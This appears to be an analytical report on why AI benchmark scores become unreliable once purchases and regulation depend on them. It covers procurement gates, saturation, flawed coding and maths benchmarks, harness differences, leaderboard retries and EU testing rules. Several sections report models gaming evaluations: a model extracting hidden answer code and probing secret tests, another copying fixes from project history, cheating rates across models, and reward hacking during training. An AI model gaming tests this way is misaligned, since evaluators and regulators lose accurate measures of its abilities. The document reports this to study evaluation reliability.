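But the ratings for different qualities were suspiciously alike. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when a set of ratings rises and falls together, was 0.98. A platform's memory has little to do with its support for open standards, so there's no obvious reason for their ratings to match so closely. Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which raters who liked a demonstration rated every quality higher. This also weakens the evidence from reweighting, because changing the weights has little effect when nearly all the ratings follow the same overall impression.

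The laboratory also helped suppliers prepare their demonstrations for the comparison, so the scores may not reflect what a customer would get without help. The researchers infer from the decimals in the averages that about three to ten people rated each platform, which makes some scores much less reliable than others. The laboratory hadn't kept individual ratings, so nobody can check how closely the raters agreed. The suppliers provided the figures for speed and cost. For credit risk, the panel judged how well a platform adapted to the subject, not whether its answers were correct.

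### Gate-then-score

Ali and colleagues propose a different method for future purchases. The buyer first excludes any platform that fails even one of a set of pass-or-fail requirements. These cover authorisation, complete records of the agent's actions, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents, where data is stored, human approval, and minimum reliability. The buyer then scores the remaining platforms and picks the best within its limits on cost and speed.

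A made-up example shows how this differs from a weighted average. A bank wants an agent to handle payments. It scores platforms 50% on task ability, 20% on ease of use and 30% on authorisation, meaning how well the platform stops the agent from doing things its user isn't allowed to do. In a separate authorisation test, platform A sends payments that its user isn't allowed to make.

| Platform | Task ability | Ease of use | Authorisation | Weighted average | Authorisation test | Gate-then-score |
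|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | Fails | Excluded |
| B | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.8 | Passes | 0.63 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | Passes | 0.56 |

The last column is a weighted average of task ability and ease of use only, in the same 5:2 proportion. As in the proposed formula, each rating *s* is first converted to a scale from 0 to 1 with (*s* − 1)/9.

With the weighted average, the bank buys A, because its good marks elsewhere make up for the unauthorised payments. Raising the weight on authorisation to 40% would put C first. But a new platform with two 10s and the same 4 for authorisation would then beat C, by 7.6 to 7.2. The bank would have to keep adjusting its weights, whereas a gate excludes every platform that fails the test.

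However, using authorisation only as a gate gives C no credit for its stronger controls, so the bank now buys B, which came last on the weighted average. A bank that values those controls can use authorisation both as a gate and in the score, in which case C wins.

The method also depends on good tests for the gates. Ali and colleagues haven't shown how it works in practice, because the bank scored only capability and did no adversarial testing, so nobody knows how many of the ten platforms would have passed. The proposal allows no unsafe irreversible actions, but a platform that let through 3% of unauthorised payments would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent trials without a failure.

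## Why scores drift from capability once decisions depend on them

A given score often won't mean the same thing next year, but a bank that rules out agent platforms with a pass-or-fail test and a regulator that restricts models above a threshold both assume it will. The tasks may have become too easy to separate the best models, the answers may have got into the training data, or the answer key may have been wrong from the start. Competition for money and approval makes some of these problems worse. Others would exist even if nobody wanted to cheat, but they did less harm when only researchers read the scores.

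### How a benchmark wears out

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark score as an imperfect signal of how good a model really is:

score = true quality + systematic bias + (noise ÷ validity)

Bias is any predictable gap between score and quality, such as the advantage of having seen the questions. Noise is random error, which averages to zero unless a developer publishes only the best of many private entries. Validity is how well the benchmark separates the best current models. Because the formula divides noise by validity, halving the validity doubles the typical random error and quadruples its variance.

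Validity is itself a sum over all the items in the benchmark. Each item contributes

weight × φ(difficulty − frontier capability) × (1 − exposure)

where φ is a curve with a single peak at zero. An item is therefore most useful when its difficulty matches the ability of the best models. If it is much easier, they all solve it, and if it is much harder, they all fail. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become, because it leaked or because developers trained for that kind of question.

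Esposito and Zhang don't specify the curve any further, but the bell-shaped exp(−*x*²/2) is a convenient choice. It equals 1 when difficulty and capability match, about 0.61 when they are one step apart and about 0.14 when they are two steps apart. An example benchmark has three equally weighted items of difficulty 1, 2 and 3, no exposure, and raw noise with variance 1.

| Frontier capability | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Validity | Noise variance in the score |
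|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 1.74 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 2.21 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1.76 |

As capability rises from 1 to 4, validity falls from 1.74 to 0.75 and the noise variance grows more than fivefold. At capability 4, the hardest item accounts for about 80% of the remaining validity. If that item is also half exposed, validity drops to 0.45 and the variance nearly triples, to 4.9. One new, unexposed item of difficulty 4 would undo most of the damage, but someone has to write it, and then a harder one for the next generation of models.

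The table also shows that validity rises before it falls, which the paper plays down. A benchmark only starts to lose validity once the best models have passed the middle of its range. Esposito and Zhang later assume that every advance in capability speeds up the loss, but their formula for items doesn't imply that. Some benchmarks are still too hard for current models. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved mathematical problems with a budget of $300 for each, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. Such a test can't yet do much to distinguish between the weaker systems, but it could become more useful as models improve.

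All five of the paper's formal results follow from its assumptions, so they organise the problem clearly but aren't evidence that these effects occur in practice. Scores get noisier as validity falls because the formula divides by validity, and useful signal moves to the harder items because the curve has one peak. Replacing items gets steeply more expensive because the paper assumes that the cost of an item rises ever faster with its difficulty. Private producers invest too little in benchmarks because the paper assumes they capture only part of the benefit. As more depends on the scores, companies try harder to influence a benchmark's design, because the paper includes a reward for high scores in each company's profits.

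The paper's only data are on pay and come from micro1, a commercial platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. They cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. The premium people earned over their main job was about 28 percentage points higher for those doing the hardest quarter of the tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter. That fits the assumption that the necessary experts are scarce. But the figures cover AI training and evaluation work in general, and few of these people may have written a benchmark item. micro1 also benefits if customers believe that expert judgement is rare.

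### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 benchmarks for saturation, which it defines as the top models scoring so close together, near the highest level reached so far, that chance could explain the differences. Saturation appeared in 29 of the benchmarks and was more common in older ones.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate random error. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models by the expected random error, but to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculate this error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of items. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 85%. With the ordinary standard error, their saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.01. Their adjustment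 treats the benchmark as having 20 items, which raises the index to 0.79, a level they class as high. When they used the ordinary error as a check, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, but the ranking hardly changed, so the finding about age is more reliable than the count.

They also found that keeping the test data private made little difference, which fits poorly with Esposito and Zhang's exposure term. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a large effect. Benchmarks curated by experts held up better, as Esposito and Zhang would expect, although differences in the benchmarks' ages may explain some of that.

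### Faulty tasks and memorised answers

Hard tasks are also hard to write correctly. SWE-bench Verified, whose scores were for years standard in announcements of new models, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, a model receives a bug report and the unrepaired code and writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests taken from the original repair. OpenAI assembled this version in 2024, after three engineers had checked each task, and used it to track a capability that matters under its Preparedness Framework.

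OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, covering 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In most of the flawed tasks, the tests were too strict. One task's tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct repair fails if it uses any other name.

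That makes 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and failed every flawed one would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement. The audit probably also missed tasks whose tests are too lenient, because wrong fixes pass those tests and the tasks would rarely appear among the ones o3 kept failing.

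OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models (a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) over 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

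Contamination can happen without cheating, because developers train models on public code and the tasks come from public code. It distorts scores especially when tests are too strict, because a capable programmer who has never seen the project will fail a task with a hidden requirement, while a model that remembers the original repair will pass. This distortion is bias in Esposito and Zhang's formula, so running the benchmark more often won't remove it. OpenAI did not estimate how many points of each model's score came from memory.

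OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working under researchers' supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

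For 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem the engineers reported was that incomplete fixes could pass. Nearly all the other problems they reported would make good models fail, and these affected about 25% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most about 75%. One model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them by guessing well, remembering the answer or finding it somewhere.

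Some models look up the solutions to benchmark tasks. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the repair from the project's history or the web in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking anything up. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying solutions this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

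The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had even more errors. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, first rechecked a random sample and found mistakes in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, as Epoch disclosed in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to its changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

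The early reviewers probably missed errors because the problems are so hard, rather than through carelessness. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so very few people can check the answers. By 2026, AI models were good enough to flag possible errors in them. OpenAI also says that better models have made flaws in its coding benchmarks easier to find. If this is right, the hardest benchmarks may contain many errors that no one will find until models can nearly solve those benchmarks.

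Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised all models' scores and left their ranking broadly the same. An investor who only wanted to know which model was best would have lost little by using the faulty version, but a regulator with a fixed score threshold could have wrongly concluded that a model fell below it.

### One model, two harnesses

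On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher if it needs fewer moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

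ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 35.2% under the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

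Astra's scores of 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter are both accurate. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different developers under identical conditions. The adapter relies on features that OpenAI's customers can switch on, so its score gives them a better idea of what the product can do. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. Many reports did this when they set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. TNW made the same mistake, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

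The same mistake could mislead a buyer choosing between developers. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A buyer who compared Astra's 99.9% with Claude's 30.2% would think Astra was more than three times as good at these games, but the harnesses may account for nearly all of the difference.

Evaluators can also understate a model's ability without noticing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the company's model Sol scored unexpectedly low. The standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,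 and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. This is a developer's account of its own product, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with it.

A published cyber score can depend on such choices too. After Astra's launch, OpenAI changed Sol's score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop attacks, from 5.5% to 11.5%. TNW, citing a Fortune investigation, reports that the higher figure came from a level of reasoning that Sol's customers can't buy. That figure is the wrong one for customers, but probably the better one for a government that wants to know what someone who stole the model could do with it.

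### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators can also disagree about how to score what a model did. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests.

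| How METR treats a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, which is METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

None of these rules is satisfactory. Counting every cheating run as a failure may understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes would credit the model with many hours of engineering work when it had stolen the answer.

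Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a figure of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while one above 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR concluded that none of its three estimates was a robust measurement. It still judged, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR may well be right, but its main independent measurement had failed, and some of the evidence it used instead came from the developer.

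Cheating is partly a result of how developers train models. Many recent gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward whenever a program confirms the desired result. If the program can be fooled, training also rewards fooling it. Goodhart's law therefore already applies during training, before any investor or regulator has seen a score.

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measures this with a benchmark called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. A test that fails to detect cheating could therefore change the ranking of models as well as raise their scores. METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how much a model cheats. Models may also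 behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Work that a program can't score

A score can be accurate for the benchmark's tasks and still mislead people about other work. Evaluators prefer tasks that a program can check because they need to score thousands of runs, and developers prefer the same kind of task for reinforcement learning. Both therefore concentrate on coding and mathematics, and a model may improve much faster there than at work where success is hard to define.

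METR has started to test this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's capability measurements in November, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress remained exponential on the longer tasks that a program could check.

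Data from inside OpenAI may show a similar gap. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* tracks the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time within the company. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. This doesn't prove that METR measured its own tasks badly, because real assignments differ from benchmark tasks in many ways, including how clear the instructions are. But a buyer whose work is as messy as OpenAI's should expect less from a model than the chart suggests.

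### Which gates open and close by mistake

The same error in a score causes opposite mistakes at an opening gate and at a closing gate.

| Failure | Effect on the score | Opening gate | Closing gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Too high | Opens wrongly | Closes wrongly |
| Cheating counted as success | Too high | Opens wrongly | Closes wrongly |
| Tests that accept incomplete work | Too high | Opens wrongly | Closes wrongly |
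| Tests that reject correct work | Too low | Stays closed wrongly | Stays open wrongly |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Stays closed wrongly | Stays open wrongly |
| Comparison across different harnesses | Favours the model with the better harness | May admit the wrong model | May restrict the wrong model |
| Saturation | Differences between top models disappear | Can't identify the best model | Can't distinguish higher levels of danger |

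The errors in this table are the usual ones, but there are exceptions. At a closing gate for cyberattacks, for example, an inflated score may be less wrong than it looks. A model that scores well because it has memorised an attack on a known flaw can still use that attack against anyone who hasn't fixed the flaw. And a model that breaks into the scoring system instead of doing its task has shown some of the ability that worries the regulator. METR's figure of more than 270 hours greatly exaggerates Sol's engineering ability, but a cyber evaluator shouldn't simply record those runs as failures.

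When a high score can block a model's release, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, and the developer has little reason to correct it. If a strict test or a poor harness makes a model look worse to customers, its developer will probably find the problem and publish it, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3. But if the same fault keeps a model below a danger threshold, correcting it could block the release. A government that relies on developers to report faulty tests will therefore hear more about the ones that hurt sales.

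Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose a coding benchmark's overly strict tests lower a model's score by ten points and leaked answers raise it by ten, so the score is right by accident. If the benchmark's owner repairs the tests but not the leak, the score becomes less accurate, and an unchanged model may pass a threshold it previously missed.

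## How evaluation records favour established developers

A faulty test or an unsuitable harness can lower any developer's score, but a developer that has tested dozens of models is more likely to notice and get the score corrected. It can also show regulators, investors and customers an evaluation record, meaning its past test results, reports and dealings with evaluators, while a newcomer with an equally good model has little to show. Branford and Kraft argue that as competitive models become more expensive to build, the rewards of benchmarking go increasingly to powerful laboratories with industry money. They don't think this requires ill intent, and they draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, in which ordinary practices, each defensible on its own, add up to a lasting disadvantage for some groups.

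Their argument is philosophical, so it can't show how large the disadvantage is. That depends on how a record gives a developer an advantage in practice, and the evidence is much stronger for some possible mechanisms than for others.

### Fixed costs

Suppose a testing programme costs $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Both pay about the same because building a test of hacking ability takes the same work however many customers the model has.

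The EU's voluntary code for the most powerful models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), gives an idea of what such a programme involves. It calls for signatories to provide qualified evaluators, enough computing time to repeat runs, and engineers to find bugs that lower a score. For most risks, it gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for designing, running and analysing the tests. Signatories normally also need independent outside evaluators, and must update their reports on their most capable models every six months.

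Training a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations already costs about $14 million, though, if a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A $5 million testing programme would add roughly a third to that. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At the same rates, its training would cost about $92 million, and the programme would add only 5%.

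Lawmakers have tried to lighten the burden on small companies. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, a level at which the programme would cost 1% of revenue. Smaller signatories of the EU code still have to do the tests, but they can send less detailed reports and ask the EU's AI Office for help. These exemptions only reduce legal duties, however. A bank can still ask an exempt developer for test results, which the developer won't have if it never ran the tests.

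### Private tries on a leaderboard

The best-documented advantage comes from the user-voted leaderboard LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of its head-to-head contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model under false names and published only the score of the version they preferred. In early 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for vision. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

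The leaderboard's scores are based on the assumption that each model *i* has a strength π*ᵢ* and beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). The leaderboard finds the strengths that best fit the votes and converts them to points. Because the votes are a sample, two equally good models will usually get slightly different scores.

A developer can exploit this by entering ten equally good versions. If the random errors follow a normal distribution, the best of the ten scores falls below a given level only when all ten do. The probability of that is Φ(*x*)¹⁰, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single score is less than *x* standard deviations above the mean. For this to be one half, Φ(*x*) must be 0.933, which makes *x* equal to 1.50. The average is slightly higher:

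∫ *x* · 10 φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁹ d*x* ≈ 1.54

where φ is the normal density. The best entry will therefore score about 1.54 standard deviations above its true strength by luck alone. The table converts this into points, assuming a standard deviation of 11. That matches the margins of about ±21 points that Singh and colleagues report for one small model, if those are the usual 95% intervals.

| Equal entries | Expected luck of the best one, in standard deviations | Expected luck in points |
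|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Cohere. Because Cohere competes on the leaderboard, they have unusual access to it and an interest in the outcome.

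LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so there is no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, as expected for identical copies. Retries still help a developer because it can keep a score that is higher only by chance. With a standard deviation of 11 points, two identical entries will differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual.

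The size of the effect is harder to settle. In a summary box, Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in the main text they give about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena replies that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That figure would fit a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for a model with many votes. If the versions are equally good, LMArena's estimate is more believable than 100 points. If they differ in quality, picking the best one also brings a real improvement, and LMArena reasonably says that a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

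LMArena also argues that the luck disappears as new users vote. It does fade, but scores matter most to buyers and investors around the launch. LMArena used to announce a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. If all votes count equally, another 2,000 would only halve the lucky part. LMArena plans to mark a score as provisional until those extra votes arrive, but only if the developer tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that tests exactly ten avoids the mark, although its expected luck is 1.54 standard deviations. Singh and colleagues instead propose publishing every private score and capping the number of versions a developer can test, for example at three.

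Singh and colleagues infer from the absence of academic laboratories that only certain developers had been told of this option. University laboratories may also have had nothing to enter, since training 27 versions of a model is expensive. LMArena answers that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can test as many versions as capacity allows. It also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

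### Data from the votes

Each private version also gives its developer data, because every vote starts with a user's question. A developer that hosts its own model sees every question the model receives, while one whose model is hosted elsewhere can request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and another 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the contests. The highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

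LMArena says that open models actually account for 40.9%. Adding the open-weight and open-source shares gives 38.6%, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. LMArena also says that it shows the best models more often to improve the user experience. That is reasonable for a website, but it gives the leading developers more material for improving their next models.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small model with different amounts of leaderboard data to find out how much the data helps. They measured how often each copy beat Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the leaderboard, and then tested general knowledge with the MMLU benchmark.

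| Share of leaderboard data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly, so the model had improved at this kind of question rather than overall. LMArena points out that another AI model judged the answers, not the leaderboard's users. Singh and colleagues defend the substitute by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard rankings and the leaderboard's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on leaderboard data. The experiment shows that the data helps on similar questions, but it doesn't measure how far the data would raise a model's leaderboard rank. The data is likely to help somewhat on the leaderboard, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025.

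Leaving the leaderboard can also put a model at a disadvantage, because its score stays based on old questions while the mix of questions changes. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models that LMArena had retired without announcing it, including about 88% of the open-weight models and 80% of the proprietary ones. The share of questions in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025, so a model that is good at Russian or Chinese may have been retired too early to benefit. In a simulation with four models and a similar shift in tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the other three. LMArena has promised to mark retired models clearly.

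### Precedent in the EU code

The EU code lets a developer do less testing if a new model resembles one it has already assessed. For each risk, Samwald and colleagues treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model under three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
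- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

The developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. It still has to assess the risks itself and send the AI Office a report.

The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The developer also needs enough insight into how the reference model works. Under the code, a developer is presumed to have this insight into its own models, but into anyone else's only if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. A newcomer would therefore need a rival's confidential information or an unusually well-documented open model.

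OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family shows how this could work. GPT-5.4 scored 156.2 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini, released 12 days later, scored 149.0. If GPT-5.4 had passed the full assessment and mini scored no higher on the benchmarks for each risk, OpenAI could release mini without outside evaluators. A new company whose first model was as capable as mini would normally need them.

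This rule makes sense because testing a weaker copy of a safe model from scratch wastes scarce expertise. The rule also doesn't help with a new flagship, which will normally score higher than anything its developer has released before. But developers can benefit from a low score under the rule, so they have less reason to elicit a model's full ability. Samwald and colleagues require a safety margin for measurement errors, but the developer applies it. The concession for models from before July 2025 favours companies that were already in the market, but it matters less as those models age.

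Another provision in the code helps newcomers. A model is exempt from the security duties, such as protecting its weights from theft, if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that scored 152.7 on Epoch AI's index. A newcomer whose model is clearly weaker than GLM-5.2 could avoid a large security bill.

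### Access to governments

Governments can also give better information and more time to developers they already know. The US has not published its review framework or stated any criteria for trusted partners, so a company that already works with the government's testers will probably find the review easier. Its staff know what the testers want, and the testers have already learned how to run its models. No public data shows how much time this saves.

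The EU code lets a developer send its report to the AI Office up to 15 business days late if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives a shorter interim report. A newcomer can be just as honest as an established developer, but the office has less evidence for judging its good faith. Three weeks is a long time at the frontier, where the leading model typically keeps its place for about seven weeks. The delay applies only to the report, though, and the developer must still finish its risk assessment before releasing the model.

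Close ties to government don't guarantee good treatment. Anthropic had reportedly submitted Fable 5 for government testing before the Commerce Department forced it offline, and the company had a Top Secret clearance when the Pentagon excluded it. The cases suggest that a good record can make a routine review easier without protecting a company in a political dispute.

### Who writes the standards

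An industry has captured its regulator when the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Leading AI developers have had many opportunities to influence the standards they will have to meet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the unpublished US framework, and Anthropic is working with other large companies to draft the severity scale for jailbreaks. OpenAI also funded the creation of FrontierMath, and Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the funding secret until OpenAI released o3.

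The evidence on the EU code is mixed. AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, recommending the code to developers as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". But according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), three chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and six vice-chairs drafted the safety chapter.

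The code's definitions give established developers influence, regardless of who drafted them. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most powerful models accept as best. The European Commission notes that only a small number of companies are in this group, so those few can largely decide what counts as best practice. A newcomer can use a different method, and the code encourages alternatives that work at least as well, but it must be ready to justify its choice to the AI Office.

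Defenders of industry involvement can reply that developers know most about testing frontier models, and that officials working alone might require tests nobody can run. They can also argue that if the largest companies had captured the process in California, the heaviest duties would not fall on them. This second reply is only partly convincing, because a large developer may welcome a rule that requires what it already does. Complying costs it little, and the rule makes growth more expensive for its rivals. Anthropic's proposal to let only a federal judge suspend a model also shows that a leading developer can ask for lighter enforcement along with compulsory tests. The rule may still be worth passing, whatever the motives of the people who proposed it.

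### Scores and capital

A developer with high scores might attract more capital, use it to buy computing power and get even higher scores. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, claims that investors now use the leaderboard's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment, though there is almost no evidence that scores affect anything beyond sales. The claim that more money leads to higher scores is much better supported, since money pays for larger models, more private versions and bigger token budgets.

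Even if both halves are real, the lead doesn't necessarily keep growing. Suppose a developer has 10% more capital than its rival, and each extra dollar brings in another 20 cents of investment through better scores. Its lead grows by 2 points, then by 0.4, and settles at 12.5%. The lead would grow without limit only if each extra dollar brought in at least one more, and nobody has measured how much an extra dollar brings in.

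### Turnover at the frontier

Epoch AI's index seems to show that no developer stays in front for long, as one should if records gave it a decisive advantage. GPT-4 led for 352 days until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times.

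But Epoch AI counts a change in the lead even when both models come from the same company. OpenAI's o1 took the lead from its o1-mini, and its GPT-5 Pro took it from GPT-5. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI led from August 2025 to June 2026 except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point, but the margin of error on GPT-5 Pro's score spans about ten points.

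OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set every record in the table. The turnover is therefore good evidence that no single model has a permanent lead, but much weaker evidence that outsiders can join the leading group.

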